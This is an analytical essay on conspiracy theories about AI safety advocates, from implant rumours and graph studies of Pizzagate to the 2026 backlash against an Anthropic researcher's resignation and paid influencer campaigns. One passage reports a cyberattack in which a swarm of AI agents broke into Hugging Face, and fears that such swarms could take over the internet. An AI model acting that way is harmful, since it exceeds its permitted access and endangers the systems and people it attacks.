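Komando's article of 6 September is about implants, but the people she accuses are Musk, Altman and Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. She complains that "nobody asked you" about their supposed plan. Her facts are mostly sound, although her headline says Altman paid to have his brain uploaded, which nobody can do, while her text says he paid for a place on a waiting list. The evidence for Thiel's part in the supposed plan is even weaker. He has funded anti-ageing research, and when a *New York Times* interviewer asked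 whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated before eventually saying yes.

Komando wants brain implants for every listener with a spinal injury who could use one, and she has twice interviewed Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink device. She worries that the men investing in these devices already own the social media feeds and AI systems that people use every day. That is a good argument about privacy and concentrated power, but the talk of a plan makes it sound like a conspiracy, even though Neuralink's patients volunteered.

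Thiel also fits badly into any theory that links Komando's story to AI safety. His foundation gave MIRI more than $1 million in its early years. But by 2025 he was giving private lectures on the Antichrist, and in recordings obtained by the *Washington Post*, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone like Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. A secret sponsor of Yudkowsky would be unlikely to talk about him that way.

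There is therefore very little evidence of a rumour that AI safety advocates want to put chips in people's heads. Zeee and Adams accuse people who warn about AI of surveillance or control of information, while Komando writes about chips but accuses the owners of technology companies. Somebody has probably combined the two claims in a post or comment thread, but none of these writers does, and it would be an exaggeration to call the combination an established conspiracy theory.

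Joe Allen, one of the best-known American campaigners against implants, is on the advocates' side. He co-founded Humans First, was the transhumanism editor of Bannon's *War Room*, and in 2023 published *Dark Aeon*, a book against merging people with machines.

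## How separate stories are joined into one plot

Rumours about implants and accusations against AI safety advocates have mostly stayed separate, but people have joined subjects with less in common into a single conspiracy theory. In autumn 2016, internet forum users combined Democratic politics, a Washington pizza restaurant and satanism into Pizzagate, the false claim that Hillary Clinton was involved in a child-trafficking ring run from the restaurant's basement. That December, Edgar Welch went to the restaurant to investigate and fired a rifle inside.

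Timothy Tangherlini, who calls himself a computational folklorist, and the engineer Vwani Roychowdhury led a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that studied how the forum users made these connections. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative frameworks* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) compared Pizzagate with Bridgegate, a real plot. In September 2013, associates of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge because the mayor of Fort Lee had refused to endorse Christie. The closures jammed traffic for a week, and the plotters said they were conducting a traffic study.

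### From forum posts to a graph

People rarely tell a conspiracy theory from beginning to end. One person posts about the restaurant, another about an email, and readers who know the rest fill in the gaps. The researchers therefore treated each post as a small sample of a larger story and tried to reconstruct that story from thousands of samples. For Pizzagate they had 17,498 posts (42,979 sentences) from a Reddit forum and its replacement after Reddit banned the original. For Bridgegate they had 385 news reports (20,433 sentences).

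Their software broke each sentence down into who does what to whom. For example, the false claim that John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, used the restaurant to hide a trafficking ring becomes three links: Podesta used the restaurant, Podesta hid the ring, and the restaurant hosted the ring. The software also replaced pronouns with the names they stood for.

It then merged names for the same actor, so that "Clinton", "Hillary" and "Hillary Clinton" became one, while the Clinton Foundation stayed separate. To do this, it turned each phrase into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for phrases of similar meaning, and grouped phrases whose numbers were close. One actor can have several roles and so can connect separate stories. Tangherlini and Roychowdhury (2020), in *Covid Conspiracies*, point out that Clinton is a former candidate in stories about politics, a founder in stories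 about her foundation and a ringleader in stories about satanic cults.

The result is a graph, in which each actor is a point, or node, and each relation is a line between two nodes. Because posts may connect the same two actors with dozens of verbs, the researchers looked for the most distinctive ones. They gave each verb $v$ the score

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{pair}}(v)}{P_{\text{corpus}}(v)}$$

where $P_{\text{pair}}(v)$ is the verb's share of all verbs in sentences that mention both actors, and $P_{\text{corpus}}(v)$ is its share of all verbs in the whole collection. Suppose "fund" makes up 10% of the verbs in sentences about a donor and a laboratory but only 1% overall. It scores $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, while a verb that is equally common in both places scores zero.

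Next the researchers looked for clusters, which are groups of nodes with more links to each other than to the rest of the graph. The clustering algorithm makes some random choices, so they ran it many times. Nodes that landed together in at least 70% of the runs formed the core of a cluster. A node that joined a core in at least 40% of runs also counted as part of that cluster, even if it belonged to another one. Finally, they looked for a small set of nodes or links whose removal would break the graph into pieces.

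### What held Pizzagate together

The main part of the Pizzagate graph covered four subjects: Democratic politics, the Podesta brothers, casual dining, and child trafficking and satanism. Forum users had connected them by reading hidden meanings into John Podesta's emails, which hackers had stolen and Wikileaks had published. When the researchers deleted the links that depended on Wikileaks, the graph broke into separate pieces. In a UCLA press release, *How conspiracy theories emerge* (Wolf, 2020), Tangherlini called the emails and the theorists' readings of them "the only glue holding the conspiracy together".

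Bridgegate formed one connected network of 386 nodes. It stayed connected when the researchers deleted Bridget Kelly, one of the main conspirators, because the remaining politicians and officials had many other dealings with one another. Pizzagate's whole cast appeared within about a month, while new people kept entering the Bridgegate story for nearly six years as reporters and courts uncovered more of it.

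*Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews* (2022), which studied a much larger collection of texts, supports part of this. It compared conspiracy texts with other texts about the same events. The conspiracy texts mixed more topics, had more connections and resembled one another more closely. This is good evidence that conspiracy theorists tend to join separate subjects, but it doesn't show that their stories fall apart more easily than true ones.

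### How Gates, 5G and vaccines became one story

The group applied the same method to the pandemic in *Conspiracy in the time of corona* (Shahsavari et al., 2020). They collected 14,712 posts from the forum 4chan and 4,377 from Reddit, mostly from the spring of 2020, and extracted 87,079 relations. They found 229 clusters, many of them tiny.

The story about Bill Gates ran through three of these clusters. In one, forum users connected him with vaccination, population control and the funding of bad research. Another was about 5G and what its radio frequencies supposedly do to the human body. The third was about how the virus was made and how it acts on cells. All three shared a node that the software labelled "facility, faulty, practice, research". Forum users claimed that Gates had paid for this faulty research and that it had produced both 5G and the virus.

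"Faulty research" probably worked so well as a connection because it could refer to almost any laboratory. A claim that one particular laboratory had developed both 5G and the virus would have been easy to disprove.

The story also used real facts about Gates, who had predicted a pandemic and paid for vaccine research. On 4 April 2020 news reports were discussing his prediction. Three days later they quoted the conspiracy theorist David Icke, who wanted Gates jailed, and by 9 April they were describing a claim that Gates had invented 5G to depopulate the world. The researchers found that the news and 4chan took up the same subjects at nearly the same time, but they had averaged the data over five days, so they could hardly tell which usually came first.

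Another cluster connected Gates with a "quantum tattoo", presumably the vaccination dye behind the microchip rumour.

The pandemic stories had no equivalent of the Wikileaks emails, so several competed. Tangherlini and Roychowdhury thought the stories might merge into one, or that new ones might keep appearing and fading. Washington State University's *COVID-19 conspiracy theories that spread fastest focused on evil, secrecy* describes a separate analysis of nearly 400,000 Twitter posts, which found that theories about Gates, 5G and vaccination often overlapped. They also overlapped with QAnon, a broader conspiracy theory that had absorbed Pizzagate, and with theories about Agenda 21, a United Nations plan for sustainable development.

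### A worked example with Musk and Gates

None of these studies covers stories about AI safety advocates, so the graph in the table only illustrates how the method would apply to them. It joins AI safety groups, implant companies and vaccine rumours through Elon Musk and Gates, counting Gates's foundation and his investment firm as Gates. Of the four asserted links, only the claim that the dye hides a chip is a real rumour, and the other three were invented for this example.

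| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Musk promised money to the Future of Life Institute | Documented |
| Musk helped to found Neuralink | Documented |
| Neuralink competes with Synchron | Documented |
| Gates invested in Synchron | Documented |
| Gates signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction | Documented |
| Gates helped to fund the vaccination dye | Documented |
| The dye hides a tracking chip | Asserted |
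| Neuralink designed the chip | Asserted |
| The Future of Life Institute scares people into accepting the chip | Asserted |
| Musk and Gates planned all this together | Asserted |

The complete graph has eight nodes and ten links, and it looks like a plot. Four of the links are asserted but not documented. Without them, nothing connects to the tracking chip, but the other seven nodes still form a chain from the Future of Life Institute through Musk, Neuralink, Synchron and Gates to the Center for AI Safety, with the dye attached to Gates.

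So this graph stays connected, unlike Pizzagate's, but the accusation disappears, because the remaining links show only that people gave money, started or invested in companies, and signed a statement. The middle link in the chain is a commercial rivalry, an unlikely connection between members of a plot. Without it, the graph splits into one piece around Musk and another around Gates. Removing both men instead would leave nothing to connect the AI safety groups with the implant companies or the dye.

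A very rich person with many interests can be used to link almost any two topics. Through Gates, one could just as easily link AI safety to malaria prevention and office software. Readers of such a graph should therefore check what each link represents before counting the links.

### What the graphs can't settle

Tangherlini and colleagues warn in their paper that two cases are too few to generalise from. Tangherlini made a stronger claim in a 2020 Route Fifty commentary, *An AI Tool Can Distinguish Between a Conspiracy Theory and a True Conspiracy*, writing that such tools make it possible to tell conspiracy theories from real conspiracies. The evidence doesn't support that yet, partly because the Pizzagate text came from forums and the Bridgegate text from newspapers. Reporters identify people carefully and keep adding new ones as a case develops, so some of the difference between the graphs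 may come from the kind of writing. A fairer test would also use newspaper reports of Pizzagate and forum posts about Bridgegate.

The deletions weren't equivalent either. The researchers removed everything that depended on one source from the Pizzagate network, but only one person from the Bridgegate network. They reply that New Jersey politics would stay connected even without the links related to the plot. That is surely right, but it means the network would look much the same if nobody had closed any lanes, so a connected graph can't be evidence that the people in it conspired.

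The claim that donors control AI safety groups could pass this test without any evidence that a donor told a group what to say. Many of these groups share several donors, so a graph of their documented grants would probably stay connected if any one donor were removed, as the Bridgegate graph did when Kelly was removed.

True plots can also fail the test, especially at first. In June 1972 police arrested five burglars at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. One of the few early clues connecting them with the White House was the name of a White House consultant in two of their address books. Anyone who dismissed that link as weak would have seen no connection between the burglary and the presidency.

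The researchers knew before they started that Pizzagate was false, so they knew which links to suspect. With a new story, someone has to find out which links are real before deleting the others, and that is most of the work of checking the story. The graph can still show which few links matter most, so a fact-checker can start with those.

The software also makes mistakes. A missing comma can make it misread a sentence, and it sometimes attaches a pronoun to the wrong person. To test it, the researchers compared its results with graphs based on *New York Times* illustrations and labelled by trained annotators. The software found 83.7% of the 38 relations in the Pizzagate graph and 82.9% of the 122 in the Bridgegate graph. But it extracted 749 relations for Pizzagate and 5,855 for Bridgegate, and this comparison can't show how many of the extra ones were wrong. The number of clusters also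 depends on how researchers run the analysis. The April 2020 preprint by Shahsavari, Tangherlini and colleagues reported 52 clusters in the pandemic posts, while the published version reported 229 in the same number of posts.

### Later work

Researchers have since developed the approach further. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) still uses the basic unit of an actor, an action and a target. *Which side are you on?* (2022) adds software that labels each actor in a conspiracy post as an insider or an outsider, which makes it easier to see whom the writer regards as a threat. In the stories about AI, such labels could show whether a writer who fears implants considers AI safety advocates enemies or, like Joe Allen, considers them allies.

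*Conflicting narratives and polarization on social media* (2025) builds separate graphs from left-leaning and right-leaning Twitter posts and marks whether the actors support or oppose each other. The same comparison would suit the AI debate, where each side describes the other as a well-funded campaign. The paper also includes a close reading of the posts, which is sensible because a word like "funds" can refer to a charitable donation or a bribe.

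*A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (2026) describes a more systematic way to remove nodes. Its software estimates how much each node contributes to classifying a text as conspiratorial and discards those that contribute little. The classifier scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish critical speech from a conspiratorial attack. A careful article about Coefficient Giving's grants and a conspiratorial one would mention many of the same people and payments, so a classifier that relied on those would probably confuse the two.

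Even a correct analysis might not persuade a believer. Hills (2024), in *The Conspiracy Frame*, asks whether a more general belief connects apparently unrelated conspiracy theories, and the evidence suggests that one often does. *Still very much dead and alive* describes research showing that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, including ones that researchers made up and ones that contradict each other. Someone who already thinks that powerful people lie about everything doesn't need the dye to connect Gates with AI. If a fact-checker disproves that link, the general suspicion remains and can support the next story.

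Tangherlini also warned in his commentary that someone could use the method in reverse, to build a new conspiracy theory from any set of subjects or to write posts that fit an existing one. He added that people on the forums were already doing this without the software.

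## How the accusations spread in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, David Sacks, then at the White House, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Kwon was defending legal demands that OpenAI had sent to its critics.

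### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. OpenAI came to suspect that he was also behind some of the groups opposing its plan to become a more conventional company, and it subpoenaed several of them for documents. One was Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had campaigned for California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

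Kwon replied that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with him. Those are fair questions to ask an organisation that takes sides in a court case, but it is less clear why answering them should require a campaigner's messages to legislators about a bill.

OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small watchdog that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, though the group hadn't filed anything in Musk's case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote the analysis of the backlash against AI safety a year later. He said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees he had talked to about its restructuring. He wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had simply asked whether Musk was paying him.

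Encode and The Midas Project denied taking Musk's money, and Kwon's public reply contained no evidence that they had. Safety groups told Zeff that the allegations were an attempt to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI could use subpoenas to obtain bank records and emails that journalists couldn't get, so it had the means to test this accusation. If it had found payments from Musk to these two groups, it would have had a strong reason to publicise them.

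### Coxon's resignation

The accusations reached a much larger audience eleven months later. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large collection of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and added that his post was not a marketing stunt.

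By the following evening the post had more than 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That was about two-thirds of the 173 million it had reached by late September, so most of the views came before the backlash had properly started. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people saw it than the view counts suggest. By 10 September, Lichtenberg (2026) was asking in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not.

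Part of the reason may be that a senior colleague agreed with Coxon in public, whereas employers usually respond to a resignation like this with a bland press statement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

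Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. Because he wasn't reporting specific wrongdoing, his warning depended on readers trusting him as an insider with nothing to gain. That made his finances and his past obvious targets for anyone who wanted to attack the warning.

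Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. Leaving was a real sacrifice, although other researchers who resigned over safety had worked in the industry for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon also has a conflict of interest, because he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and arguably stood to gain from embarrassing its main rival. But he was warning about the whole industry, and a general slowdown would probably make his OpenAI shares worth less too.

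### From "psyop" to "hoax"

Within days, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). They tied it to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Both motives are possible, since congressional elections were coming in November and open-source models compete with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell. But almost any week of 2026 was close to an election or the release of an open model, so the timing is weak evidence of a plot.

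On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and a July cyberattack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman supported him that weekend and asked the government to help with international coordination.

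Donald Trump responded on the Monday in a series of Truth Social posts, covered in the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and alleged "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Basu reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments.

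Trump didn't say who the conspirators were or what they had done in secret, so there is nothing to check. China may well have been pleased, but that isn't evidence that it was involved. It would also be pleased by an American recession that it had no part in causing.

Trump's better question about motive was when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, is at least a partial precedent. It supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, and its smaller rivals complained that restrictions on advertising would protect its lead. Sacks had made a similar complaint about Anthropic in 2025, accusing it of regulatory capture. Both men think the warnings aren't what they seem, but their assumptions can't both be true of the same rules. Trump's question assumes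 that regulation would ruin the leading AI companies, while Sacks's accusation assumes that they would profit from it.

Some of what Trump posted that day is also hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". He claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. If the president has to stop an AI company from doing bad things, then he and the advocates agree that AI needs some control, but disagree about how much and who should exercise it.

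The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, during a live interview at the *All-In* Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told thousands of executives, investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang has long called the risks overblown. Nvidia makes the chips that companies use to train most advanced AI, so a slowdown would cost it a lot of money.

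Basu thinks Trump was adding his own grievances to a story that his Silicon Valley allies were already telling. The dates fit, since the podcast used the word "psyop" the week before the president used the word "conspiracy". The story could have reached Trump without a secret channel, because Sacks was advising him while hosting the podcast, and they all appeared together at the summit.

### Whether someone planned the resignation

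On 15 September the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published one of the more detailed versions of the accusation. Goertzel helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and leads SingularityNET, a project to build it, so he would lose a great deal if governments halted such work. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that a committed "doomer" went to work inside the AI companies and then chose when to go public, with help from a network that knew how to handle the media. He rejects the picture of a programmer who became frightened by what he was building.

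Goertzel's evidence is biographical. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates philanthropy, Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers service with the same main donor, had for years advised ambitious young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Coxon also told *Time* that he hoped to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts for the public.

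If these details are right, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he trained a large model, and readers who took him for a convert were probably wrong. The details are evidence that donors selected him, but they are very little evidence of who decided what he would write in September 2026. By his own account, Coxon spent three years after that scholarship helping OpenAI build more capable models, which would be odd if he were working for people who want that work to stop.

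Goertzel doesn't claim to have proved the rest. He calls Coxon's fears "heartfelt" and says only that the timing probably wasn't a coincidence. The stronger claim that the resignation was part of an organised group's strategy to manipulate the media needs evidence from before 8 September, such as a shared draft or a schedule.

Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, came closer to providing some on 24 September. Its founder, Mike Solana, has worked for many years at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. In a summary on X, Pirate Wires reported that Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but its sources said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked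 Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that would overlap with Coxon going public. By the next morning, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) had reproduced the summary on Free Republic, a conservative forum.

The summary relies on unnamed sources and includes no reply from Coxon or DEY. It also contains two claims, one much more serious than the other. If the firm stepped in after the thread took off, hiring it would be understandable, since Coxon had a hundred million views and no press officer to handle enquiries. The only thing to criticise would be his denial, which would still matter because he was asking people to trust his word.

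The claim about Soares is more serious. If it's true, someone at the firm knew about the resignation before the public did and arranged other clients' interviews around it. Goertzel would then be right that the publicity was planned, as Émile Torres suspected at the time. That wouldn't show that Coxon was insincere or that a donor had told him what to say, since publicists promote sincere people too. An email to a television producer dated before 8 September would confirm the planning, and the firm's invoices would show who paid for it. Pirate Wires seems right to argue that the public has an interest in knowing who was behind the publicity, given how much it affected the debate on regulation.

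### Ten thousand tweets

Tyler Johnston studied Coxon's attackers while Pirate Wires was looking into Coxon's supporters. Johnston wanted to know whether the backlash was sincere scepticism about well-funded philanthropy or a coordinated campaign with links to the AI industry and the White House. He published his results on 25 September in Model Republic, which is connected with The Midas Project.

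Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the story. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and plotted the daily frequency of each. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety with the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. The liability argument is an ordinary policy position rather than a conspiracy theory.

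Versions of all nine accusations had been around for a long time. Each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, which Johnston thinks probably explains the sudden interest in METR.

He attributes much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with a stake in the outcome. They included:

- the White House;
- the *All-In* podcast;
- the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz;
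- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with ties to the industry;
- Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against AI regulation and doesn't disclose its donors.

A handful of other commentators had uncertain links to the industry. But some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to it, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams of Natural News. A few came from the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI safety as industry hype. Adams and Stewartson would probably agree on almost nothing else, so a single campaign is unlikely to have recruited both.

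Johnston's list of accounts is valuable because anyone can check who runs them and what they posted. His evidence for coordination is weaker, mainly because he chose accounts that had taken part. Suppose each of 1,000 commentators has a constant 5% chance of attacking AI safety in any week. A researcher who selects everyone who did so in the third week of September will find about 50 people, but only two or three of them will have done so in any other given week. A graph of those 50 people's activity will show a twentyfold surge in that week, even though the rate among all 1,000 stayed the same.

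The real surge can't all be an artefact of this kind, because such a widely seen thread gave everyone something to argue about, and Johnston also followed the accounts over several weeks. But the example shows why he needed a comparison group. He could have run the same searches on accounts that praised Coxon. Their posts would surely have spiked in the same week and repeated one another's phrases, and many of the people posting would have had salaries that come from the same few donors. If both groups produce the same graph, Johnston can't use it to distinguish a campaign from many people reacting to the news.

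Sorting the posts by software also adds some uncertainty, because someone who jokes about being part of a psyop uses the same words as someone who means it, and an AI tool may not always distinguish the two. Two people could check the results by classifying a few hundred of the posts by hand, without knowing who wrote them, and comparing their answers with the software's.

Johnston runs a group that campaigns on AI companies, and he is open about which side he is on. He also had good reason to resent accusations of secret funding, because the biggest of those companies had subpoenaed him a year earlier to find out who was behind him.

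Researchers have studied at least one campaign that they knew for certain was coordinated. Before South Korea's 2012 presidential election, the country's intelligence service secretly ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary citizens, and a later court case made the list of accounts public. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2020) compared those accounts with regular users in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*. They found that the best clues were traces of agents working together, such as several accounts posting the same message at almost the same moment, rather than the individual account characteristics that people usually look at when they hunt for bots. They also found that the campaign had only a limited impact on political discussion.

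Someone could look for the same traces in Johnston's 10,000 tweets. Identical wording posted within minutes by accounts that don't normally interact would be much better evidence of coordination than a shared topic in a busy week. It would also distinguish the political groups, which presumably plan their messages, from people like Adams, who probably joined in without being asked.

### Paid posts on both sides

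Payments are better evidence of an organised campaign than similar opinions. On 16 November 2026, Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers on X had likely taken money, over more than a year, to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Some articles defended selling chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns appear to have run through Urban Legend, a marketing company that *WIRED* had already linked to similar work. Most of the posts did not disclose any payment.

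One post did disclose that it was an advertisement, and it mentioned Build American AI, a "dark-money" group, which can spend on politics without naming its donors. Dowdell connects the group with Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, which he links to Trump's AI adviser.

Dowdell's word "likely" matters because one labelled post is good evidence that Build American AI paid for that post, but weaker evidence about the other influencers, who might have shared an article because they liked it. Model Republic did publish its data, so other people can check the pattern. If the report is correct, this is astroturfing in the strict sense, because readers took advertisements for spontaneous opinions.

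Leading the Future, the fund that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped to start, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Build American AI, its advocacy arm, launched a $10 million advertising campaign that November in favour of a single national policy on AI. Most of this money was spent openly on politics, and how much of it reached influencers is not public.

AI safety advocates also pay for publicity. The Future of Life Institute funds people who make videos and other online content about AI through its Digital Media Accelerator, which it advertises on its website. ControlAI sponsors YouTube videos. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area about how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, joined a panel there on how to talk to regular people about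 catastrophe.

The largest known electoral donation on the advocates' side came from an AI company. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025, but it gives critics a much better example of a company paying to shape regulation than anything in Coxon's biography.

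Both sides pay people to make their case, and the important difference is whether the audience knows about the payment. A viewer who hears "this video is sponsored by ControlAI" can discount it accordingly, but someone reading an unlabelled paid post about doomers doesn't know to do so. The same standard applies to a creator who takes a grant from the Future of Life Institute and doesn't mention it, and evidence of a network of such creators would be as newsworthy as Dowdell's story.

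### Lessons from the 5G rumours

Researchers have studied much more closely how the rumour about 5G and Covid-19 spread. In *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory*, Ahmed, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2020) collected Twitter posts from the week around the end of March 2020 when the hashtag #5GCoronavirus was trending in the United Kingdom. Their data covered 6,556 users, and they sorted a sample of 233 tweets by hand.

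| What the tweet did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked 5G with Covid-19 | 81 | 34.8% |
| Denounced the theory | 75 | 32.2% |
| Expressed no view of its own | 77 | 33.0% |

Almost two-thirds of the tweets therefore came from people who weren't promoting the theory. Many of these people were attacking it or joking about it, and Ahmed and colleagues concluded that they had unintentionally raised its profile, because every mocking tweet helped keep the hashtag trending. The team also found one account that existed only to spread the theory, and no authority figure actively arguing against it.

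Many posts containing "psyop" or "doomer cult" are jokes or rebuttals, so a large count is poor evidence of how many people believe the accusation. Advocates who share an absurd headline about themselves to laugh at it may also introduce it to people who would never have visited Natural News. Such sharing helps an obscure website more than it helps the *All-In* hosts or Trump, who already have large audiences.

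Prominent people did much to spread rumours during the pandemic. In *"Corona? 5G? or both?"*, Bruns, Harrington and Hurcombe (2020) traced the 5G story through public Facebook posts from January to April 2020. It began among people who already believed in conspiracy theories, many of whom had objected to 5G before the virus appeared, and reached a much wider public once celebrities took it up and news outlets covered them. For the factsheet *Types, Sources, and Claims of COVID-19 Misinformation*, Brennen, Simon and colleagues (2020) examined 225 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Politicians, celebrities and other public figures were responsible for 20% of the claims, but those claims received 69% of the social media engagement.

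Unlike the 5G rumour, which spread from the fringe to famous people, the AI accusations came from prominent people early on. Sacks was a White House adviser when he wrote about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and President Trump made the accusation within a week of Coxon's resignation. Adams published his article about a "psyop" the day after Trump's posts and several days after the podcast. A fact-check aimed at obscure accounts would therefore have missed most of the audience.

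Automated accounts probably mattered less than people tend to assume. In *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies Are Populated by Twitter Bots?*, Ferrara (2020) analysed 43.3 million English-language tweets about the virus and found that likely bots were promoting political conspiracy theories in the United States, while human users were more concerned with public health. But promoting a story doesn't guarantee that it spreads. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 true and false stories on Twitter and found that the false ones spread further and faster. Bots sped up both kinds by about the same amount, so the difference came from people, who were more likely to pass on the false ones.

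That research predates language models that can write a thousand different posts making the same point, and older bot-detection methods were already prone to mistaking real people for bots. Nobody can rule out that automated accounts joined in during September 2026. X also ended free access to its data in 2023, which makes a study on the scale of Ferrara's much harder to repeat and probably helps explain why a campaigner's keyword search is among the best evidence available. But every account that Johnston names belongs to an identifiable person or organisation, and the most influential ones had large enough audiences that they didn't need bots.

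## Surveys of who believes conspiracy theories about AI

Psychologists have tried to measure belief in AI conspiracy theories by asking people how far they agree with statements about plots involving AI. This is more direct than counting posts, which shows only how often people repeat an accusation. The main studies concern suspicion of AI and of the companies and governments that use it. They included no questions about the people who warn of AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how many people believe the accusations against AI safety advocates.

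### What makes people suspect an AI

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest of these projects, with 1,897 participants in four studies. The first was the survey of 300 Americans that linked conspiracy beliefs about AI to a feeling that AI threatens society. Participants rated ten statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Five were accusations that powerful people use AI for harmful purposes, and five were accusations against AI itself. The average rating was 3.17, which leans towards disagreement.

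People agreed more with the conspiracy statements if they thought AI could operate without human help (a correlation of 0.32), and less if they thought its interests matched those of humans (a weaker correlation of −0.19). Agreement did not clearly vary with how intelligent or how easy to understand they thought AI was.

A survey can't show whether seeing AI as autonomous makes people suspicious or the other way round, so the researchers ran experiments. In the first, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an invented AI that recommends products in a shopping app. The descriptions varied in whether ShopWise needed instructions from users and whether it aimed to serve users' interests or those of the app's developers. Participants then rated five statements, including one that governments or corporations used ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society.

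The second experiment, also with 400 Americans, replaced ShopWise with ChatBanker, a chatbot that served either the customer or the bank. The third repeated the shopping experiment with 400 Americans and 397 people in China. The table gives average agreement with the conspiracy statements, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | AI needs users' input | AI acts without it | AI serves the company | AI serves users |
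|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, US | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.97 |
| Banking, US | 2.59 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| Shopping, US and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.70 |

Both features affected people's answers in all three experiments. After allowing for the other factors, autonomy accounted for 8.6%, 3.2% and 5.2% of the variation in answers, and whose interests the AI served accounted for 3.4%, 2.7% and 6.0%. These effects are small to moderate. Every average stayed below the midpoint of 4, so the descriptions mostly made people disagree less firmly.

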